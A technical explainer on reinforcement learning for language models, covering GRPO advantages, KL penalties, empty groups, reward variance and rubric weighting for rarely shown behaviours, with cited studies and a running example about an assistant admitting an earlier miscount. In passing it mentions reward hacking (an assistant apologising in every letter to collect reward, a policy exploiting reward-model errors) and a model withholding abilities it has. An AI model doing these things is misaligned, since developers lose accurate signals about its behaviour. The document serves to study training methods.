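# Reward signals for training behaviours that a language model rarely shows

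## How rewards train a language model, and what makes a behaviour rare

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Developers first train the model to continue text from books and the web, then turn it into an assistant in post-training. Part of post-training is imitation, in which developers raise the probability of example answers that somebody else wrote. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers of its own and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. The training program then makes the better-graded answers more likely and the worse-graded ones less likely.

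Training with rewards can only work on what the model writes. Many behaviours that developers want to encourage or eliminate appear in only one response out of hundreds. A grader that checks for such a behaviour gives nearly every response the same mark, so comparing the marks provides little information for training. How much harm this does depends on how rewards change the model and why the behaviour is rare.

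### One training step

In the vocabulary of the field the model is a *policy*: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One step of training runs like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a set that the developers have put together.
2. The policy generates $G$ responses to each prompt, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each response is a *rollout*, and the $G$ rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
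3. A grader gives each rollout a reward $r_i$.
4. The program turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward and, often, dividing by the group's standard deviation.
5. An optimiser changes $\theta$ so that rollouts with a positive advantage gain log-probability and rollouts with a negative advantage lose it.

The next training step samples from the updated policy. Rollouts from the policy being trained are called *on-policy*, and text from another model, another prompt or an editor is called *off-policy*.

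The quantity to increase is the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. The program usually cannot differentiate the reward itself, which may be a pass or fail from a checking script or a verdict in words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way round this. For one prompt, $J$ is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that sum is again an average over the policy's own responses, this time of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the particular response leaves the average unchanged and makes it less noisy. The reward minus its baseline is the advantage $A$, and the result is the policy gradient:

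$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes response $y$ more probable, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the move. The estimate averages over responses sampled from the policy, so a response that is never sampled contributes nothing to it, however high its reward would have been.

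Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and compared rollouts only with others for the same prompt. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its advantage is

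$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The original run used groups of 64. In the method's basic form, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a single remarkable sentence in a long response gets the same credit as the paragraphs around it.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts received the same grade. Some researchers regard this as a bias and remove the division. However, this reduces the weight of prompts where only one or two rollouts succeeded, which are the ones that matter for a rare behaviour. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group is *empty*. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports empty groups for up to 80% of prompts in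 tool-use training, though this count includes prompts that the model already answered perfectly every time.

### The penalty for drifting

A policy that follows the reward without restraint can end up producing repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the objective becomes

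$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised; *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. According to Lambert, most training from human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026, while many runs that train reasoning on checkable answers have dropped it.

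The penalty is large where the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model found unlikely, and raising a rare behaviour means doing just that. One might expect it to be a serious obstacle. The known solution of the penalised objective suggests otherwise. The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

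Suppose the reward depends only on whether the behaviour is present, and is higher by $\Delta$ when it is. The formula then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, which is about 22,000 for $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. (GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the formula is only a rough guide there.) With ordinary settings, a rare behaviour can therefore become common, provided training gets anywhere near the optimum. If the reference model gives the behaviour a probability of exactly zero, the probability stays at zero.

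GRPO uses another older copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which generated the current batch of rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes this copy from the reference. A training program may make several updates on one batch, and the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures how far the policy has moved since sampling. Once an update has pushed a token's ratio past a set limit in the direction of its advantage, that token stops contributing to the gradient. This keeps training stable, but Lambert warns that it can exclude rare, important tokens and keep the model from producing them more reliably.

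### Where the reward comes from

A script can check a sum or a piece of code, but no such script exists for most of an assistant's behaviours, so developers use one of the following.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. A grader, normally another language model, checks each criterion and adds up the results to get a score. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. It includes hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, and looser principles, such as using engaging language.

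An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade responses. A pointwise judge scores one response alone, perhaps from 1 to 5, and a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one. The distinction between LLM judges and rubrics is blurry. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes rubrics as what judge prompts became as they grew more detailed, and some developers give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score.

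A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra output layer that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The preferred response is usually the one that a person or a model rated better overall. A *contrastive reward model* is instead trained on *contrastive pairs*, in which one response shows the target behaviour and the other does not.

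A pairwise judge needs two responses to compare. A reward model is trained on comparisons but then scores each response on its own. Its score is a continuous number, whereas a rubric item is usually answered yes or no.

### What makes a behaviour rare

The *base rate* $p$ of a behaviour is the share of rollouts that show it, for a given policy and set of prompts. The same model can have a base rate of 40% on one set of prompts and almost 0% on another, and the rate changes as training updates the policy.

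Sometimes a behaviour is rare because the situation that calls for it is rare. If a model responds well half the time when a user mentions a medical emergency, but only one prompt in fifty mentions one, the good response appears in 1% of rollouts. A model that shows a behaviour 1% of the time on every prompt has the same overall rate for a different reason. Developers choose the prompts, and Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this choice determines which situations the policy explores. A low overall rate may therefore reflect the prompt set more than the model.

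In other cases the situation is common and the model seldom responds in the desired way, although it can. Here the experiments of Clay and colleagues are informative. They took several open models from the Qwen family and trained each to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward essentially for the complete quotation and nothing for a near miss. They measured how often each model produced it before and after, over 10,000 samples:

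| Model (billions of parameters) | Base rate before | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (7) | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 (1.5) | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in size and training as well as in base rate, so comparing them in the table does not isolate the cause. Better evidence comes from changing the base rate within each model. When the researchers used imitation to raise the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate from 0.48% to 14.04%, the same reward then raised it to 98.7%. When they lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate to 0.00%, it stayed there after training.

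There does not seem to be a fixed threshold, however. Another Qwen model started at 3.92% on a competition mathematics problem, slightly above the starting rate of the model that had mastered the quotation, but an all-or-nothing reward raised it only to 10.2% (measured on 128 samples). The base rate strongly influences the outcome, but the task and the training set-up clearly matter too.

The model may also be unable to produce the behaviour yet. This is hard to distinguish from producing it very rarely, since a behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 samples could easily be absent from 10,000. On the mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues also tried a reward with partial credit for intermediate steps, and the success rate rose from 3.92% to 92.2%. The model could apparently produce parts of the solution far more often than the whole. A version in which they had suppressed the correct answer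 still never reached it, although its partial credit rose during training. These experiments used single targets and a purpose-built reward, so they do not show how well partial credit would work for loosely defined behaviours such as candour or tact.

A model might also withhold a behaviour it is capable of, and the measured base rate would then understate its abilities.

Training may aim to make a rare good behaviour more common or to remove a rare bad one. The equations are the same in both cases, with the reward reversed. As training reinforces a good behaviour, it appears more often, which gives later steps more examples to learn from. Suppressing a bad behaviour instead makes examples scarcer, so the last instances are the hardest to find by sampling.

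### A running example

In this invented example, developers want an assistant to tell users, without being asked, when one of its earlier answers was wrong. A user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 20 April, and the assistant replies 47 instead of 48. The user then asks for a letter to a landlord that mentions the number of days. A response shows the target behaviour if it supplies the letter and points out that the earlier count was off by one. It does not show the behaviour if it repeats 47, or if it uses 48 without mentioning the error.

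Every prompt in the training set contains an earlier mistake of this general kind, so the assistant always has something to correct. It can recognise such mistakes and will admit them if the user asks, but it seldom volunteers the correction (the base rate is $p = 0.5\%$). For each prompt the developers sample a group of $G = 8$ rollouts.

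## Why a rare behaviour leaves almost no gradient

Real graders make mistakes, and many award partial credit. To isolate the effect of rarity, suppose for now that the grader always gives a rollout a reward of 1 if it shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. In the running example, a letter that points out the earlier miscount gets 1 and every other letter gets 0. The expected reward then equals the base rate $p$.

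### Groups without a single success

The rollouts for a prompt are independent samples, and each lacks the behaviour with probability $1-p$. The chance that all $G$ of them lack it is therefore $(1-p)^G$. A group is also empty when every rollout succeeds, so *Where Groups Split* (2026), a paper on choosing which prompts to emphasise in training, gives the total chance of an empty group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a rare behaviour the first term is negligible. The second is large:

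| Base rate $p$ | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 16 | No success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.5% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 72.6% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The running example has $p=0.5\%$ and $G=8$, so about 96% of its groups contain no success. In a batch of 256 prompts (2,048 rollouts), only about ten groups on average contain a letter with the correction, and nearly all of those contain exactly one. Each prompt yields a success about once in 25 visits.

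The reward contributes nothing to the update from the other 246 groups. If the training program still applies the KL penalty to them, they only pull the policy back towards the reference model. This pull is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, but later it works against any progress from the ten useful groups.

The table assumes that every prompt has the same base rate. Suppose instead that the average of 0.5% comes from 1% of prompts on which the assistant corrects itself half the time, and that it never does so on the rest. Then about 99% of groups contain no success. For a given average, uneven base rates always produce more groups without a success than even ones. The successes also all come from the same few prompts, and what the policy learns there may not carry over to the others.

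### How often groups are empty in practice

Most published measurements come from mathematics, where empty groups are common even though developers usually pick problems that the model can sometimes solve. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports zero reward variance in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. This count includes groups in which every answer was correct, so part of the rise may reflect the model getting better at the easier problems.

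In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula above to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in another collection, Big-Math. They calculated that 44% of groups would be empty at $G=8$. When they drew groups directly from the recorded answers, the result was within two percentage points of that figure. The 44% again includes both kinds of empty group.

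The relevant number for a rare behaviour is the share of groups in which every response fails. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, counted these all-wrong groups separately and found them on more than 35% of problems in training runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. They also compared checkpoints from two training methods and found that a higher share of all-wrong groups went with a worse relative test score ($r=-0.86$). This correlation does not establish the direction of causation, since a weaker model will also fail more often.

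Empty groups do not fully explain slow learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 mathematics problems through five training runs with groups of eight. The problems that improved most slowly had usable groups in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. But each of the 156 had a usable group in at least one run, and 35 of them improved slowly even though they had usable groups at least as often as the average problem that the model learned.

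*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on practical experience, recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first training step.

For rare behaviours, the advice in *What Broke & Why* should also include logging the number of successes. A group in which every attempt succeeds and a group in which every attempt fails both have zero variance, but they need opposite responses.

### The average gradient shrinks with the base rate

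One might hope that sampling enough rollouts would solve the problem. More samples do make the estimate of the gradient less noisy, but the gradient they estimate is itself small. To see this, let $S$ be the set of responses to a prompt that show the behaviour. The base rate is the sum of their probabilities, $p=\sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Differentiating, and then multiplying and dividing by $p$, gives

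$$\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=p\sum_{y\in S}\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in S\big]$$

The fraction $\pi_\theta/p$ is the probability of a response given that it is a success, so the last factor is an average over successes. Moving the parameters in the direction of this average makes a typical success more likely. The average need not shrink as successes become rarer, but it is multiplied by $p$, so at a base rate of 0.5% the expected gradient is one two-hundredth of the average.

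*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this to imitation. The average over successes is the gradient of $\log p$, which directly maximises the likelihood of success. Training on expected reward instead follows the gradient of $p$, which has an extra factor of $p$.

A toy model illustrates how much this slows training. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls the behaviour, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Then $p$ grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$, and going from 0.5% to 5% takes more than seven times as long as going from 5% to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real policy shares its parameters between many prompts and behaviours, but one should still expect a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise.

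Under the same model, reducing the probability $p$ of a bad behaviour from 0.5% to 0.05% takes nearly ten times as long as reducing it from 5% to 0.5%.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which for $k$ successes is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With one success in eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and $\sigma$ is about 0.33. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}\approx2.65$, and each of the seven failures gets about $-0.38$. In an evenly split group, the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. (The exact figure depends on the convention: with the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses in its analysis, the lone success gets 2.47.)

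Bay and Yearick worked out the effect on the whole group's update. If $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the successes and $\bar s_-$ the average over the failures, the update is exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Without the division it is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. For one success in eight, the coefficient is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for an even split. Relative to an even split, the division therefore gives a lone success about one and a half times the weight it would otherwise have.

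Scaling by $1/\sigma$ helps only when the group contains a success. On the slow mathematics problems in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, this factor averaged 2.84 in usable groups, 17% more than on easy problems. But the slow problems had usable groups less than half as often as the easy ones, which far outweighs the increase in scaling.

GRPO is less suited to rare behaviours than theoretical accounts can suggest, because those accounts often assume very large groups. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, in the large-group limit, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success probability $p$, and each prompt's gradient is weighted by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 14 at a base rate of 0.5% and 2 at 50%. The target stays essentially the same, since *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that GRPO still optimises a quantity that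 rises with the probability of success. With groups of eight, however, a behaviour at 0.5% receives only about 19% of the average update that the large-group theory predicts.

Other ways of scaling are possible. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, called MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward, which boosts rare successes more strongly. The next table compares the three in the one-parameter model, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-=1$, with groups of eight:

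| Advantage | Update with one success in eight | Average update at $p=0.5\%$ | Average update at $p=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | 0.109 | 0.0044 | 0.219 |
| Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 0.331 | 0.0131 | 0.464 |
| Divided by mean (MaxRL) | 0.875 | 0.0343 | 0.496 |

The average update for the rare behaviour is about 50 times smaller than for the even one in the first row, 35 times smaller in the second and 14 times smaller in the third. Rescaling cannot remove the gap, because the update from an empty group is zero whatever number a method multiplies it by.

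The updates are also erratic. With GRPO, a prompt from the running example contributes nothing on 96% of its visits, and on the rest it produces a step about 25 times the size of its average one. The direction of that step depends on a single success. Every token in the successful rollout gets the same advantage, so a joke at the start of the letter is reinforced as much as the correction. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many successes, but they may not with only ten successes per batch, especially if the policy starts to repeat them.

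A response can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the running example the arithmetic was always wrong, so an assistant that apologises for its arithmetic in every letter will always be right. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, studied lucky guesses at mathematics problems. GRPO gives a lone correct answer in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, whether the model worked it out or guessed. They tried giving every correct answer the same advantage, however rare it was. For a model with half a billion parameters, average scores rose by about 4.5 points on four tests with a small set of possible answers, but by only 0.2 points on four with free-form answers.

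Their fix would also remove the extra weight on rare successes, which is a real drawback here. It seems better to keep that weight and include prompts where the behaviour would be a mistake, such as conversations where the earlier count was correct.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The yes/no reward is a special case of a more general limit, first described by Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any reward between $-1$ and 1, they proved that

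$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The last term is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. The average reward does not appear, so the gradient is as small when all the likely responses are equally bad as when they are all equally good.

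This bound is loose for a yes/no reward. At $p=0.5\%$ the standard deviation term is about 0.17, while the exact calculation above has a factor of 0.005. Unlike the exact calculation, the bound also covers graded rewards. Because it is only an upper limit, a large spread in rewards allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one.

The result extends to PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little reward variance still contribute little compared with the others. If every prompt in the batch has little reward variance, rescaling enlarges the noise along with the signal.

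Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which rewards were low and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning raised the reward less on these prompts than on others, and it did worse relative to imitation on datasets where such prompts were more common. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of imitation beforehand worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after imitation on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it achieved after imitation on all of them. This fits the derivation above, since imitation raises the log-probability of a given response directly, without the factor $p$.

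Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives all the likely responses nearly the same score and the reward variance is therefore low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power $-1/3$.

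To test this, they needed to know the true reward, so they let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stand in for human judgement. They trained five new reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The pairs came partly from the policy itself, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and partly from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They also built a compressed version of the true reward, which kept its ranking but separated the responses less. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy with each. Some of the rewards compare as follows:

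| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models did better than training on the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward and 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at $-0.283$ when measured on the policy's own responses and $-0.507$ on UltraFeedback.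 The average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. That design partly explains the negative correlation for accuracy, and they caution against generalising from it. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where a policy trained on an inaccurate reward can start to exploit the reward's errors, and the true reward may fall.

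The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so if a reward model shrinks all the differences within a group by the same factor, the division cancels the shrinking. Low variance should therefore do less harm under GRPO, at least while the small differences still carry information. Identical rewards within a group provide no training signal under either method.

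When a behaviour appears in 0.5% of responses, a perfect yes/no grader is an extreme example of an accurate reward that trains a model poorly. Its reward variance is only 0.005 because it gives the same score to the 99.5% of responses that lack the behaviour.

### An experiment with graded rewards

In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiments, described earlier, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 mastered the quotation with an all-or-nothing reward, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached a success rate of only 10.0%. The larger model's reward stayed low for about 40 steps and then rose rapidly, much as the toy model would suggest. The researchers call the smaller model's run a failure, but its success rate grew twentyfold, which looks more like a weak gradient than an absent one.

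They then replaced the reward with one based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If $D$ is the distance between the response and the quotation, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is $1-D/n$. Two responses that both lack the full quotation can receive different rewards, so a group without a success can still produce a gradient.

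With the partial-credit reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 48.8%. The smallest model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 7.0%, against 0.71% with the all-or-nothing reward. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, remained at 0% with either reward, as did every model that the researchers had trained to suppress the quotation. Partial credit evidently helps only if improving on the responses a model already gives leads towards the target.

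A graded reward can also make the final result worse. After imitation had raised its starting rate, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the exact quotation less often with the graded reward than with the strict one, although the 8-billion-parameter model, given the same head start, reached 100% with both. A copy with one wrong letter gets a reward of about 0.985, so correcting it adds little.

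The mathematics experiment used a more elaborate reward. The problem, from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), was to count the pairs of integers between $-100$ and 100 that satisfy an equation. A judge model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution for five intermediate steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The later steps earned more to keep the policy from completing only the easy ones. The correct answer, 117, earned 1, and the answer 118, which comes from counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. Repetitive reasoning and a missing final answer reduced the reward.

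With the graded reward, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached a success rate of 92.2%, compared with 10.2% (13 correct answers in 128 samples) with the all-or-nothing reward. When the researchers first raised the success rate to 26.6% by imitation, the two rewards led to nearly the same result, 85.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and 86.7% with the graded one.

The version trained to suppress the correct answer stayed at 0% correct, but its average graded reward climbed to about 0.6. A solution with the wrong final answer earns that much if it completes all five steps or answers 118. The policy may therefore have recovered most of the reasoning but been unable to produce the correct final number.

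Clay and colleagues built both graded rewards by hand for a target they knew exactly, rather than learning them from pairs of responses. Edit distance requires the finished text, and the five steps came from a worked solution to one problem. The letter to the landlord has no equivalent of either. A response that silently uses 48 might be closer to admitting the error than one that repeats 47, or it might be further away because it hides the mistake. Somebody has to decide which, or find a way to infer it from examples.

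## What rubrics and LLM judges do when the behaviour is seldom there

The grader in the previous section checked for a single behaviour and never made a mistake. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on training with rubrics, treats this kind of pass/fail reward as a rubric with only one criterion. Most rubrics have several criteria, and the LLM judges that apply them make mistakes. As a result, groups are seldom empty, but this does little to reinforce a rare behaviour.

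### How a rubric adds up its criteria

If $s_j$ is the judge's mark for criterion $j$ (usually 1 or 0) and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the rubric in the running example has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine concern the letter itself, such as whether it is polite and whether it makes a clear request. The tenth is whether the response points out the earlier miscount. Half of the responses meet each letter criterion, independently of the others, and 0.5% meet the criterion about the miscount.

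A criterion adds $w^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the reward, where $w$ is its share of the total weight and $p$ is the proportion of responses that meet it. Each letter criterion adds 0.0025, while the correction adds 0.00005, about a fiftieth as much. Together, the nine letter criteria account for 99.8% of the variance.

Hardly any group is empty now, so a developer who monitors only empty groups will see nothing wrong. But about 96% of groups still contain no correction. In those groups the tenth criterion adds zero to every reward, so the update depends entirely on the other nine and trains the policy to write better letters.

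In the remaining groups, one response gets an extra 0.1 for the correction, the same as it would get for meeting one more letter criterion. When the reward depended only on the correction, a lone success had an advantage of 2.65. Here its advantage averages about 0.6, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that comes mostly from the letter criteria. In roughly a quarter of these groups, the response with the correction scores below the group's average because its letter is poor, and the update makes that response less likely.

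Real criteria are not independent, which can make things worse. For example, a correction lengthens the response, so a criterion that rewards brevity may cancel out the reward for the correction.

Giving the correction a larger weight helps only in the 4% of groups with a success. In those groups, if the correction counts for more than the nine letter criteria combined, a response that contains it will always outrank one that does not. In the other groups, the weight is multiplied by zero for every response. The larger weight also increases the denominator, but by the same amount for every response, so this effect cancels out when GRPO standardises the rewards. A heavy weight also magnifies the judge's mistakes on that criterion.

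### Weights for importance and weights for training

Developers usually weight each rubric criterion by how much it matters in a finished answer. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this weight falls on criteria that can influence training. They sampled groups of responses from two open models on 1,300 prompts. Some prompts involved images, and others came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

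A criterion is dead if no response in the group meets it and saturated if every response does. Between 20% and 33% of criteria were dead, and another 17% to 26% were saturated. Neither kind affects the advantages, yet together they held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories. The weights people assigned were almost uncorrelated with how much the marks varied.

A criterion can be dead even if the model sometimes shows the behaviour. The training runs used groups of 16 responses, and a behaviour with a base rate of 0.5% would be absent from all 16 in 92% of groups.

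POW3R adjusts the weight of each criterion during training. After each pass through the data, it calculates the standard deviation of the marks for each criterion on each prompt and compares this with the average for similar criteria. Criteria on which responses differ more gain weight and the others lose it, by a factor that stays between 0.67 and 1.5. The final evaluation uses the original weights. In the diagnostic data, adjusting the weights widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25% to 37%.

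The results for one model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, were typical of the image tasks:

| Reward used for training | Average rubric score | Responses that meet every required criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.6% | 14.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 42.8% | 14.6% |
| Fixed weights | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Fixed weights, categories balanced | 47.9% | 18.7% |
| POW3R | 48.8% | 20.2% |

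The all-or-nothing reward produced no improvement, although the model already met every required criterion on 14.7% of prompts. Many of those successes may have come from prompts that the model handled well every time.

POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons across six models and two datasets. It also needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps to reach a given score. This figure is rough because the researchers evaluated the policy only every 83 steps and compared POW3R with whichever fixed-weight method was slower at each score.

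POW3R is slightly counterproductive for a rare behaviour. The weight of a dead criterion drifts down towards 0.67 of its original value. This has no effect while the criterion stays dead, but when a success appears, its reward can be up to a third smaller. The weight recovers only on the next pass through the data, when the same prompt is unlikely to produce another success.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing that describes each exam question by its difficulty and by how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A model predicts both properties from the text of a criterion, so they can be estimated before any response succeeds. The method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary rubric training with GRPO and 0.8 points higher than POW3R. On medical and scientific prompts, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty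 bands, including the hardest. Better weights can apparently help with difficult criteria, but they have no effect in a group where every response fails the criterion.

### Ties and finer scores

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judge gives one overall score, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes/no questions.

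Both overall scores and yes/no questions produce ties. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can give only five different rewards, and if it gives eight competent letters a 4 each, their rewards don't show which is better. Ten equally weighted yes/no criteria allow eleven rewards, but two responses that fail the same criterion get the same mark for it even if one came much closer to meeting it.

In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how common such ties are by applying yes/no rubrics to pairs of responses where the preferred one was already known. The two responses tied in 140 of 488 pairs from InfoBench and 115 of 444 pairs from IFBench, both instruction-following benchmarks.

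To reduce ties, they used the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. When the judge is about to write "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word, and the criterion's score becomes

$$d_j=P(\text{true})-P(\text{false})$$

A confident yes might score 0.98 and a hesitant one 0.2. The rubric then adds up these scores in the usual way.

On InfoBench, this method put the better response first in 98 of the 140 tied pairs, compared with 63 for random scores. On IFBench, it got 68 of 115 right, compared with 67 for random scores. The method also preserved most of the originally correct rankings, while random scores did not. This last comparison is weak, because one could keep the yes/no ranking and use the probabilities only to break ties.

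Jiang and colleagues also trained a rubric writer and a judge together and used them as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on two benchmarks rose from 56.1 to 65.4, whereas it rose to 63.0 with Skywork, a conventional reward model. This comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

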